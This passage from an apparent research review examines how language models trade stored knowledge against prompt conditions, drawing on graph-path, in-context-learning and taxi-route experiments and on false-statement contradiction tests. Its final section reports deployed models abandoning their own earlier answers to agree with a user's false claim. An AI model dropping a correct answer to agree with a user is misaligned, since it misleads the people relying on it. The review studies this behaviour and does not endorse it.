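For the 10-node graph, they made the lists by randomly dropping 40% or 60% of the links. Global accuracy reached 100% early in training, while local accuracy rose more gradually. Local accuracy rose faster when they dropped fewer links, which they attribute to denser graphs being easier to memorise. But part of that difference could be luck, since a stored path of three links stays intact about 22% of the time when 40% of the links are dropped, but only about 6% when 60% are.

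With 50 nodes instead of 10, global accuracy rose more slowly and local accuracy rose faster. Exist accuracy was still above local accuracy, so some answers used real links that the list did not allow. The model had trained on paths of three to five links but could produce correct paths of more than ten. Each list covered at most ten nodes, so a path within it could have at most nine links without visiting a node twice. The model therefore probably produced the longer paths by joining links stored in its weights into routes it had never seen.

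The larger graph reduced the stored graph's advantage, but the team also changed the test by building the lists differently. For the 50-node graph, they chose up to ten nodes for each list and kept every link between them.

First, memory is less useful. If a list covers ten nodes, including the start and target, it contains both intermediate nodes of a memorised two-intermediate path only about 2.5% of the time. A model that ignores the list therefore gets far more training samples wrong than it would on the ten-node graph with 40% of the links missing, which could explain why local accuracy rose faster.

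Second, the condition is easier to satisfy. Every stored link between two listed nodes is allowed, so a model that has memorised the graph only needs to check which nodes appear in the list. It could reach high local accuracy without using any of the links in the prompt. To detect this, a tester can include all the nodes but leave out one link between two of them.

The claim that structure comes first is therefore well supported for the ten-node graphs but uncertain beyond them. Repeating the experiment on the 50-node graph with randomly dropped links would show how much of the change was due to size.

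Local accuracy could also lag because search is hard for small transformers to learn, so the model may use the list but not yet be able to find the route. Testing with invented names cannot show whether this is the cause, because a model trained from scratch has learned nothing about symbols outside its graph. A second model, trained on a new random graph in every prompt, has no fixed graph to memorise, so the time it takes to learn the task shows how much of the delay comes from search alone.

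### A task in which use of the prompt comes first

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found the opposite order. They trained two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labelled images, then a third for the model to label. One of the labelled images always showed the same character as the third, usually in a different drawing. The 12,800 characters had 20 drawings each, and every character kept the same label throughout training.

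A model can solve this task in two ways. It can find the matching image in the prompt and copy the label next to it. Singh and colleagues call this in-context learning. It can also memorise which label belongs to each character and select that label from the two in the prompt. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning, because the model relies on a stored relation but needs to see the label in the prompt.

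During training both strategies give the right answer, so the team wrote special prompts to separate them:

| Test prompt | Answer from the matching image | Answer from the stored label |
|---|---|---|
| Labels replaced by 0 and 1 | Correct | No better than chance |
| Right label present, but no matching image | No better than chance | Correct |
| The two labels swapped | The prompt's label | The stored label |

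The prompt with swapped labels is a contradiction test, and the context-following rate is the share of answers that give the prompt's label. The model first learned to copy labels from the prompt. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it used both copied and memorised labels, and gradually shifted towards memorised ones. By the end, the context-following rate was close to zero. When the right label appeared without a matching image, the model chose it 98.7% of the time.

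However, when the right label was missing from the prompt, the model named it only 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.008% for guessing. A closed-book question would therefore have suggested that the model had stored almost nothing, even though stored labels decided nearly all of its answers to the swapped prompts.

#### Why context use appears and then fades

Singh and colleagues describe the two strategies with a small mathematical model. In simplified notation, its loss is

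loss = (E<sub>p</sub> + μ) · E<sub>w</sub> + α · K

E<sub>p</sub> is the remaining error of the strategy that copies from the prompt, and E<sub>w</sub> is the remaining error of the strategy that uses the weights. K is large when the network holds both strategies at once, and α sets how strongly they compete. The errors are multiplied because learning either strategy is enough to reduce the loss. The strategies also share some components, so progress on one can help the other.

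The constant μ determines which strategy lasts. Copying from the prompt is faster to learn in this model, so it appears first. If μ is 0, perfect copying brings the first term to zero, and the slower strategy can add nothing. If μ is above 0, some loss remains until the slower strategy is complete, and competition then removes copying. In simulations, copying appeared and then faded when μ was 0.1, but stayed when μ was 0.

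In the real task, copying may be slightly worse in the long run because the model has to match two different drawings, whereas the stored label never varies. The team therefore made the matching image in the prompt identical to the one the model had to label. The context-following rate then rose towards 1 and stayed there. With the same change, a 12-layer model given eight labelled images per prompt also showed no sign of a decline, but this is weaker evidence because context use had not completely faded in the ordinary 12-layer run either.

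The order of training also affects whether a model learns to use the context. The team first trained a model on data it could solve only by recalling labels stored in its weights, then switched it to the ordinary data. The model briefly used the context after an early switch but not after a late one. A model that already answers well from its weights may therefore never learn to use the prompt, unless its training data include cases where the stored answer is wrong.

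Other work finds the same early use of the prompt. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) studies it in a task where a model classifies vectors. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* identifies properties of the training data under which context use emerges and later disappears. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation, in which a simple approximation of the memorised solution is close to the general rule, so a model passes near the general rule on its way to memorising. The paper calls this underfitting, as Dai and colleagues call path reuse. An underfitted model can therefore rely mainly on its prompt or mainly on its weights, depending on the task.

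### What decides the order and the outcome

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) varied the training data to see which of its properties matter. They trained eight-layer models on short biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major. A run took four to six hours on one graphics processor, so other researchers need little computing power to repeat it.

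When each document stated a person's details only once, the model learned to recall them but not to use a prompt. When documents stated the details twice in different words, the model learned to do both, and it learned to use the prompt first. In contradiction tests, this model consistently followed the prompt, even though it gave the stored answer an average probability of 0.998 when the prompt contained no biography.

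The team then replaced 1% of the details in the first statement with false ones. The model still followed the prompt early in training, but it switched to its stored answers once it could recall them well. It also became worse at using the prompt to answer questions about people it had never seen. By the end it answered only 31.5% of these questions correctly, although it had no stored answers to interfere. A constrained query can therefore fail because training on familiar items has weakened the model's general ability to use a prompt.

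Making some people much more common than others largely prevented this. With the same 1% of false details, accuracy on unseen people was 84.0%. The model answered from memory about the most common 5% of people but followed the prompt for the rarest 5%, sometimes even when it could recall the right answer.

These experiments suggest that a network first uses the strategy it can learn faster, then settles on the one that makes fewer errors on the training data. On the ten-node graph, the network quickly memorises the links, but the stored paths often break the conditions, so it eventually switches to using the list. In the biographies with false details, the model quickly learns to copy from the prompt, but copying is wrong 1% of the time, so it comes to rely on recall for people whose details it has learned well.

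The amount that a model has to memorise affects which strategy is faster:

| Experiment | Relations to store | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, 10 nodes | At most 90 links | Graph first, conditions later |
| Dai and colleagues, 50 nodes | At most 2,450 links | Graph slower and conditions faster than with 10 nodes |
| Singh and colleagues, 1,600 characters, 5 drawings each | 1,600 labels | Use of the prompt never emerges |
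| Singh and colleagues, 12,800 characters, 20 drawings each | 12,800 labels | Prompt first, stored labels later |
| Kim and colleagues, 50,000 people | 200,000 details | Prompt first, recall later |
| Kim and colleagues, 100,000 or 200,000 people | At least 400,000 details | Prompt only, recall does not develop |

The pattern is suggestive, but the tasks differ in more than size. Copying a label or a birth date takes one step, but a path may take several. The graph experiments also test restrictions, while the other two test contradictions. In the largest biography runs, each person may have appeared too rarely for the model to memorise the details, so recall might develop with longer training.

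### From small models to large ones

Some developers publish checkpoints of their language models, so researchers can check the order directly. Kim and colleagues tested Pythia, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and OLMo-7B. They asked the models for the capitals of real countries, with and without a false statement in the prompt. To measure how well the models used the prompt alone, they also described 100 invented countries and asked for their capitals.

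The models learned to use the prompt before they could recall the capitals. At first they followed the false statements, but they later shifted towards their stored answers, and larger Pythia models shifted further. At the end of training, Pythia-6.9B gave the stored capital in 87% of contradiction tests and the prompt's capital in 5%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 55% and 39%.

This is the reverse of the order in the path reuse experiment. The early stage in which a model knows the graph but not how to use conditions therefore probably does not explain errors in a fully trained language model. But naming a capital does not require a search, so a similar test with restricted paths could give a different result.

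The 0.1% run may be more relevant, because no training set can cover all the conditions that people might write. A graph with M links can form 2<sup>M</sup> different lists, or about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100 links. But a large language model can learn to follow lists from text on many subjects and apply that skill to a new one. A model trained on only one graph cannot do this, so the experiment may overstate how much data a large model needs. The length of the training texts may also matter, since *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) associates more informative context with greater reliance on the prompt.

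All links in the path reuse experiment are of one kind, and the model learns about them in one format. In ordinary text, two people may be colleagues, relatives and rivals, and a condition may allow only one of these relations. Dai and colleagues turned graphs into stories with 40 types of relation, but they used them to study path compression, not whether a model follows conditions. Ordinary text also mentions some relations far more often than others. The biography results suggest that common relations will override conditions more often than rare ones, so a tester should report results for common and rare relations separately.

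The list format can itself cause errors. *Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference* (2026) compared edge lists, which give one link at a time, with adjacency lists, which group each node's neighbours. Models did better with adjacency lists, and the advantage grew with the size of the graph, probably because an edge list scatters a node's links over a long stretch of text. Low local accuracy on a large graph may therefore partly reflect the format. A tester can check this by writing the same condition in both formats.

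The small models also had no instruction tuning, and its effect is hard to predict. After Kim and colleagues tuned two larger models on a public set of instructions, the context-following rate rose from 5% to 78% for Pythia-6.9B and from 39% to 72% for OLMo-7B. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that tuning reduced context-following in three model families when the false statement was short and unsupported, and made almost no difference when a coherent passage supported it. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuning can make models worse at extracting information from a user's text.

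Even a little further training can change the outcome. Kim and colleagues took a small model that almost always followed the prompt and trained it for 500 more steps on documents about 1,000 people, with some false details included. It then gave its stored answer more often, especially where it was most confident. A model that had first learned from inconsistent documents gave its stored answer less often after further training on consistent ones. A model tested only at the end of its original training therefore has to be tested again in the version that people will use.

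## Checking whether the stored relations are correct

An answer that breaks a condition may have been wrong before the tester added the condition. Suppose a graph links A to B, B to C and C to D, but a model asked for a path from A to D answers "A C D", although A has no link to C. The tester then lists the three real links and tells the model to use only those, and the answer stays the same. The list had no effect, but the stored path was already faulty, so this is not a case of a correct stored path overriding the condition. Removing the condition would not correct the answer.

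Counting answers with invented links as ignored conditions can distort the failure rate. Suppose 83 of 100 source-target queries produce a real path and 17 produce a path with an invented link. The tester then adds conditions that rule out each stored path. The model repeats 25 of the 83 real paths and gives an invented link again in 14 of the other 17 cases. Counting all 39 errors gives a failure rate of 39%, but the model reuses only 25 of the 83 real paths, or 30%. The gap between exist and local accuracy is 25%, because it leaves out the 14 invented links but still divides by all 100 queries. The tester should report the 17 queries with invented links separately, because users will encounter those errors even in prompts without conditions.

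### Path compression

Dai and colleagues found that a small model can learn a graph almost perfectly and then get worse with further training. They built graphs of 1,000 nodes with a stochastic block model, which divides the nodes into communities and links two nodes with probability p<sub>in</sub> if they share a community and p<sub>out</sub> if they do not. They trained six-layer models on shortest paths, without listing the links in the prompt, and counted an answer as correct only if all its links existed in the graph.

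| Communities | p<sub>in</sub> | p<sub>out</sub> | Accuracy at epoch 1 | Epoch 7 | Epoch 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.904 | 0.979 | 0.888 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.967 | 0.978 | 0.898 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.959 | 0.851 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.962 | 0.970 | 0.831 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and each figure is the mean of three runs. The number of communities is 1,000 in the paper's text but 100 in its results table. This section uses the table's number, because with 1,000 communities each would contain only one node and p<sub>in</sub> would have no effect. In the last setting, the share of wrong paths rose from 3.0% at epoch 7 to 16.9% at epoch 49.

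Dai and colleagues attribute the decline to path compression. A model that has learned a path from David through John and Kim to Scott may later answer "David to Kim to Scott", although David has no link to Kim. To test this, they measured how far each wrongly predicted node was from the node before it. Three links was the most common distance, and its share grew during training.

The high number of three-link errors is weak evidence, because most pairs of nodes in this sparse graph are three links apart. With 100 equal communities and a p<sub>out</sub> of 0.01, a node has about 11 outgoing links. Roughly 110 nodes lie two links away and about 600 lie three links away, so a model that chose wrong nodes at random would also make mostly three-link errors. The share of three-link errors grew during training, which is better evidence because the graph stayed the same.

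The team also reports that models skip bridge nodes, which connect communities, and jump to nodes with more outgoing links. The shift towards nodes with more outgoing links is small. As accuracy fell, the average number of outgoing links from wrongly predicted nodes rose from 0.06 standard deviations below the graph's mean to 0.025 above it. Bridge nodes are also common in the graphs with 100 communities, where over 90% of links connect different communities.

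Accuracy fell little on graphs with 10 communities, perhaps partly because they have more links per node. Their shortest paths are therefore shorter, with fewer nodes to skip. But the number of links per node cannot explain all the differences in accuracy loss, because the last 50-community graph and the last 100-community graph in the table both have about 21, and accuracy fell by 0.080 on one and 0.139 on the other.

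Dai and colleagues measure compression directly with the uncompressed ratio, which is the length of the predicted path divided by the length of the true one. If the true path is the shortest possible and the predicted path reaches the target, a ratio below 1 means the model invented a link. A ratio of 1 does not guarantee a real path, because a path of the right length can also contain an invented link. The ratio fell in all three architectures they tried, and adding layers did not prevent the fall.

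The ratio also fell in models trained on prose. The team built a 500-node graph of people and had a language model write an 80-word story for each path. They trained models of 6 to 24 layers on these stories, prompted them with a person's name and checked whether the names in the resulting story followed a path in the graph. The ratio peaked early, when the training and validation losses were already fairly low, and later settled at a lower level. But a story can skip a person on a path without claiming that the people before and after them know each other. Tests on prose should therefore check the relations a story states, not just the order of the names.

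### When the model skips a node

Dai and colleagues explain compression with a simplified mathematical model. They assume that a trained network mixes two sets of probabilities, for where a random walk on the graph would be after one step and after two. Let T<sub>xy</sub> be 1/outdeg(x) if x links to y and 0 otherwise, where outdeg(x) is the out-degree of x. The matrix T² then gives the two-step probabilities, and the network's prediction is

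P(y | x) = λ<sub>1</sub> · T<sub>xy</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> · (T²)<sub>xy</sub>

The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set how much each number of steps counts. Suppose v links to m and m links to u, but v has no direct link to u and no two-step route to m. The probabilities of the correct next node m and the skipped-to node u are

P(m | v) = λ<sub>1</sub> / outdeg(v)

P(u | v) = (λ<sub>2</sub> / outdeg(v)) · Σ<sub>m′</sub> 1/outdeg(m′)

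The sum covers every node m′ that lies between v and u. Since outdeg(v) appears in both lines, it cancels, and the network prefers the invented link when

λ<sub>2</sub> / λ<sub>1</sub> > 1 / Σ<sub>m′</sub> 1/outdeg(m′)

With four intermediate nodes of out-degree 10, the sum is 0.4 and the threshold is 2.5. With four of out-degree 2, the sum is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If the two weights add up to 1, λ<sub>2</sub> has to exceed 0.71 in the first case but only 0.33 in the second.

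Skipping is therefore easiest where several routes with few side branches meet again at u. If a single bridge node lies between v and u, the threshold equals that node's out-degree, which is at least 1. The formula makes a lone bridge node relatively hard to skip, which fits poorly with the finding that models skip bridge nodes.

A larger problem is that the formula leaves out the target node, which every query supplies. Without the target, the one-step term gives every neighbour of v the same probability, so the network would reach the right destination mostly by luck. A network that is 97% accurate must be using the target. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that a small transformer's next node depended mainly on the current node and the target. Dai and colleagues conclude in their proof that the best next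 step depends on both, but they then leave the target out of their prediction formula.

Including the target changes the thresholds. Suppose that, for one target, the training paths from v pass equally often through four nodes that all lead to u. Each of the four nodes has a one-step probability of 1/4, and u has a two-step probability of 1, so the threshold is 0.25 regardless of the four nodes' out-degrees. With a single bridge node, the threshold is 1. Skipping could therefore be much easier than the published condition suggests.

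It is still unclear why a network would keep any weight on two-step links. Wang and colleagues prove that if predictions depend only on the target and the current node, the training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each node came next in the data. Because u never directly follows v, the best probability for u after v is 0. But if a combination of target and current node never occurred in training, any prediction for it fits the data equally well. If this account is right, skips should appear mainly in unseen combinations, which a tester can check by scoring seen and unseen combinations separately.

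### Storing links one by one or as a map

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* contrasts two ways a network can store the same links. In associative memory, each node u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a matrix W records which nodes are linked. The score for v as the next node after u is Φ(u)<sup>T</sup> W Φ(v), which is high only for real links. This memory is precise but supplies one link at a time. In geometric memory, the score is Φ(u) · Φ(v), and nodes that are close in the graph have similar vectors, even if they never appeared together in training. Geometric memory is therefore able to relate distant nodes as well, though only approximately.

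The paper tests these accounts on path-star graphs, in which several separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The model is given the last node of one path and has to write the whole path, starting from the centre. Only the first step is hard, because each node after the centre has only one possible next node. With associative memory, the model would have to trace the path backwards, link by link, before writing anything.

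The team trained models on every link in both directions and on the full paths to some of the end nodes, then tested them on the other paths. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, the models chose the first step with up to 100% accuracy, even when the path training gave feedback only on that step. The first and last nodes of the same path had more similar vectors than nodes from different paths. This pattern appeared even in models trained only on single links, so they had arranged the nodes into a map without being trained to find paths.

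When the prompt lists the links, however, models with ordinary next-token training fail on even tiny path-star graphs, so a failed search could look like path reuse here too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) removed this weakness almost entirely by training a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. The model solved close to 100% of path-star problems with listed links.

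Geometric memory could also explain path compression. If two nodes have similar vectors because they are two links apart, the model may give a high score to a direct link between them that does not exist. The paper mentions false associations as a possible side effect but does not test whether they cause skipped nodes. The timing is compatible with this explanation, since on tiny graphs associative memory formed within two training steps and geometric memory took about 100, while Dai and colleagues saw compression increase late in training. But the path-star results come from small and mid-sized models on specially shaped graphs, and the paper says that the two kinds of memory are hard to separate in a network with many layers.

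A model may also lack links that follow logically from the ones it has stored. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, trained models on artificial worlds of 1,024 states. In one world, moving left and moving right undid each other. Models with ordinary training learned the transitions they saw but did no better than chance on unseen ones that followed from such rules. When the team hid the intermediate states from the input, accuracy on the unseen transitions averaged 96% for three of the rules they tried. Accuracy was much lower on transitions that needed more inference. A transformer trained on two-step paths scored 95% on transitions that took one round of inference and 49% on those that took two.

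The same change helped when they fine-tuned language models on family relations between renamed people. Training on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", which leave out the person in between, raised accuracy on unseen grandparent relations from about 1% to 73%. The models still did not learn to infer a person's child from a statement about that child's parent, so the source-target query has to run in the same direction as the constrained one.

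### The New York taxi study

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used taxi routes to show that a model can find routes between two points well and still fail when it has to leave its usual path. They represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and the direction of each turn, such as north or southwest. They trained separate models on shortest routes, slightly varied shortest routes and random walks.

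On new pairs of start and destination, the models produced valid routes 96–99% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of cases. The team tried to reconstruct a street map from the routes that the random-walk model generated. Their method added a false street only when it could not otherwise fit a route onto the map. This map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed above others. As a control, the team added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. This suggested that the model's errors were not just random.

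In another test, the team sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. A valid route to the destination always remained. The share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66% when 1% of turns were replaced, and to 6% when 10% were replaced. The random-walk model was far more robust and still produced valid routes 51% of the time when 75% of turns were replaced.

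A restriction can have a similar effect, because it rules out the familiar path and forces the model to continue from nodes it has rarely visited on the way to that target. But the taxi prompts stated no conditions, so the model could not have failed by ignoring one. The failures suggest an extra control for tests on graphs, which is to ask source-target queries that start from the nodes on the permitted path.

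#### What later work found

The random-walk model had stored a better map than its routes suggested. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) used the model's internal activity to identify which intersection the taxi had reached, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also set the model's internal position to a given intersection and fed it a legal turn. The correct next intersection then showed the largest increase in activity for 76.6% of streets, and an increase among the five largest for 93.3%.

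Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal turns to the model losing track of its position on this map, especially on long rides that were still far from their destination. When they strengthened the internal signal for the correct position, success in their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of its position therefore explains some of the failures, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed after the change.

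The original criticism still holds for the models trained on shortest routes. The same method reliably identified the position for only 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on exact shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained on varied routes. Both models almost always failed the detour test. They are also closer to the models of Dai and colleagues, which learned from shortest routes.

The training method also matters. Teoh and colleagues trained on the random walks for six epochs instead of one. When random legal turns replaced 75% of the model's choices, ordinary training gave valid routes in 85% of cases, compared with 74% in the 2024 study. Training the model to predict either the next internal state or several future tokens raised this to 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better handling of detours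 after training on shortest routes, but its test replaced only 1% of turns.

Results on random walks were better with extra epochs, but extra epochs reduced accuracy on Dai and colleagues' graphs. Random walks show many routes between the same places, which may keep a model from learning false links, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

When a model invents a link halfway along a path, a short follow-up query can help a tester tell whether the model lacks the correct link or lost its place. The tester can start a new query at the node just before the error and ask for the same target. If the model now continues correctly, it has stored the link and probably made the error because the original path was longer. If it repeats the invented link, the stored relation is probably wrong.

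### Repairing stored paths by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) can partly reverse path compression. Dai and colleagues first trained a model on half of the valid paths in a graph with 1,000 nodes and 10 communities. Its accuracy was 0.853 after one epoch, 0.753 after three and 0.679 after six. They then fine-tuned each version on 20% of the paths, either from the original training data or new.

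Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce correct paths, raised accuracy by at most about 0.2 and sometimes made the six-epoch version much worse. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that gives the model rewards for paths it writes itself, raised accuracy by at most about 0.3, and the results depended little on whether the paths were new. But the reward checked the model's links against the real graph, so PPO also had information about links outside the fine-tuning data, which may explain its advantage.

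The analysis by Wang and colleagues supports that explanation. They show that a basic form of reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct paths, is equivalent to supervised training on the correct paths the model has just produced. Reinforcement learning helps because the model tries paths that were not in the original data. In their 100-node experiment, more supervised training on the same data steadily lowered test accuracy, while reinforcement learning raised it.

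Reinforcement learning also made the answers less varied. The model eventually gave only one path for each pair of start and target, and its test accuracy began to fall. A penalty for moving too far from the original model preserved more variety but limited the gain in accuracy.

If this loss of variety leaves a model always giving the same path, testers can easily write a condition that rules that path out, but the model may no longer be able to produce the alternative from memory.

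## Testing deployed models with statements that contradict what they learned

Outside testers rarely know what text a deployed model learned from, so they usually rely on facts that almost any model will have stored, such as the capitals of countries. In the standard test, the tester states something false and then asks about it: "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" The model has followed the prompt if it answers "London" and given its stored answer if it answers "Warsaw".

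This prompt doesn't make clear which answer the user wants, so the result measures a tendency rather than an error rate. The tester has to choose the facts, the form of the false statement, the wording of the question and any instruction about which source the model should use. Researchers have made these choices differently, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between their findings.

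### Origin of the test

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. In one passage, for example, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and reported the memorization ratio:

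M<sub>R</sub> = p<sub>o</sub> / (p<sub>o</sub> + p<sub>s</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of tests in which the model gives the original answer, and p<sub>s</sub> the share in which it gives the substitute. The ratio leaves out all other answers, so it can differ from one minus the context-following rate. For example, if the model gives the original answer in 25 of 100 tests and the substitute in 55, the ratio is 25/80, or 0.31, while one minus the context-following rate is 0.45.

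The team tested Google's T5 model after fine-tuning it to answer questions from passages. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the fine-tuning data but 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not occur in that data. The model therefore ignored the passage mainly where fine-tuning had taught it the answer. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

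Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argued that swapping a name makes a passage incoherent. For example, a text that calls London the capital of the USA may still mention the Washington Monument, which points to the original answer. The team instead had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting a false answer. When the prompt contained only such passages, the memorization ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. With swapped names, both models often kept their stored answers.

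The ratio rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4 when the prompt also contained a passage supporting the stored answer. For some models, the ratio also depended on the order of the two passages. Llama2-7B had a ratio of 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the contradicting passage came first. Search results often contain both kinds of passage, so a test with a single false passage may overstate how readily a search assistant departs from its stored answer.

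Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used a single sentence giving a false capital for a country as the contradiction. They ran 62,992 such prompts on GPT-2 and on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Larger models more often answered with the capital learned in training, and all but the smallest models did this more often when the country was common in the training text. Models were also less likely to adopt a common false capital, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir. Longpre and colleagues had found that models adopted popular substitutes more readily when the answers were people's names and the questions were familiar, so the effect of a familiar false answer is unsettled.

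### Size, frequency and further training in 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals test on 31 open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They used 47,299 prompts about 218 countries, and also tested five other relations with 193 to 532 prompts each. The table gives the average share of stored answers and its rank correlation with model size, where +1 means that a larger model always gave more stored answers. The last three columns show how many percentage points the share changed after the developer trained a base model further.

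| Relation | Stored answers | Correlation with size | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 30% | +0.48 | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athlete's sport | 22% | +0.80 | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Book's author | 18% | +0.81 | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Company's headquarters | 7% | +0.77 | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Company's founder | 7% | +0.81 | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
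| Official language | 58% | +0.43 | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |

The 7% for founders is low partly because many of the smaller models had never stored the founders. If a model has stored 20 of 100 founders and gives the stored name in 7 of the 100 tests, it has kept 35% of its stored answers. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes the same weakness in the memorization ratio. The results for capitals and official languages are safer to interpret because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of them when the prompt contained no false statement.

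Missing knowledge also inflates the effect of model size. The correlation with size is weakest for capitals and official languages, which most of the models had learned, and much stronger for the other relations. Larger models probably give more memorised answers partly because they have memorised more, not only because they are more likely to answer from memory when the prompt contradicts it.

The trend is also uneven within families. In the Pythia family, the 2.8-billion-parameter model gave the stored capital in about 64% of prompts, compared with 34% for the 6.9-billion model and 44% for the 12-billion model. The 2.8-billion model, which had the highest rate, was the largest Pythia model that Yu and colleagues tested.

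#### Common and rare countries

Seventeen of the 31 models gave the stored answer clearly more often for countries whose names are more common in ordinary text. Pythia-12B gave the stored capital in 10.9% of prompts about the tenth of countries with the rarest names and in 74.5% of prompts about the tenth with the most common names.

Qwen3-14B showed no such effect. It gave the stored capital at most 2.4% of the time in any tenth, so any difference would have been small. But its base version gave the stored capital 21–32% of the time and showed no rise either, so low rates alone cannot explain the exception. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 models, which trained on 36 trillion tokens compared with Pythia's 300 billion, may have stored even rare countries firmly. Alternatively, general word counts may poorly reflect Qwen3's private training data.

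#### Further training

The share of stored answers, averaged over the six relations, fell by 12.7 points from the Qwen3 base models to the finished ones, but rose by 20.9 points from the Ministral-3 base models to the Instruct versions. Results also varied within a family, so a result for one model size is a poor guide to another. For book authors, further training lowered the share by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 7.2 points in Qwen3-14B.

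These shifts may differ in normal use. The team gave every model the same raw text, without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply, and allowed ten tokens for an answer. This tested all the models in the same way, but it took the instruction-tuned models out of their usual format and left the reasoning models too few tokens to reason before answering.

### Wording and surrounding text

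The wording of the question had the largest effect. With the standard question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B gave the capital it had memorised in 0.0% of prompts. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", still after the false statement, the share was 95.0%. Without "Of course", it was 71.0%. The gap between the best and worst of five wordings was only 7 to 16 points in GPT-2, but exceeded 80 points in some models of every other family.

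Fouilhé and colleagues do not identify the cause. A question right after a statement resembles a reading exercise, where the answer is normally in the text, while "Of course" may signal that common knowledge follows. A tester who used only the standard format would have concluded that Qwen3-14B always follows the prompt.

A longer false passage had a more consistent effect. When the team replaced the one-sentence statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, the share of prompt answers rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. In the base version of Qwen3-8B, it rose from 39% to 97%. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' results for coherent passages.

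Coherence may not fully explain the effect, because unrelated text sometimes worked too. In Pythia-2.8B, placing 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of prompt answers from 29% to 93%. Placing the same text before the false statement raised it to only 41%, so the gap between statement and question mattered more than the length of the prompt. In many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, however, the same text in the gap lowered the share, by up to 38.8 percentage points. Tests that compare a sentence with a passage should therefore also include unrelated text of the same length as the passage.

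The team also changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London." This is true, and it gives the model no reason to answer "London". Yet the smallest Pythia model gave "London" a higher probability than "Warsaw" in 97% of such prompts, compared with 96% for the false statement. It had been repeating a name from the prompt rather than following the statement. In Pythia-12B, adding "not" reduced the share from 51% to 9%. Adding "not" is a simple control for any contradiction test, since it shows whether the model uses the sentence's meaning.

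### When the model has already given its own answer

Jeripity Venkata tested five deployed models on 450 PopQA questions, such as who directed a film. In the simplest version, the prompt was one sentence with a wrong name, followed by the question. A second version quoted the model's earlier answer in the same message. In a third, the model's answer appeared in the conversation as its own reply, and the next message contradicted it and repeated the question. The first column of figures gives the share of questions each model answered correctly without any statement, and the other columns give the share of answers that agreed with the false statement.

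| Model | Correct without a statement | False statement alone | Own answer quoted | Own answer given earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
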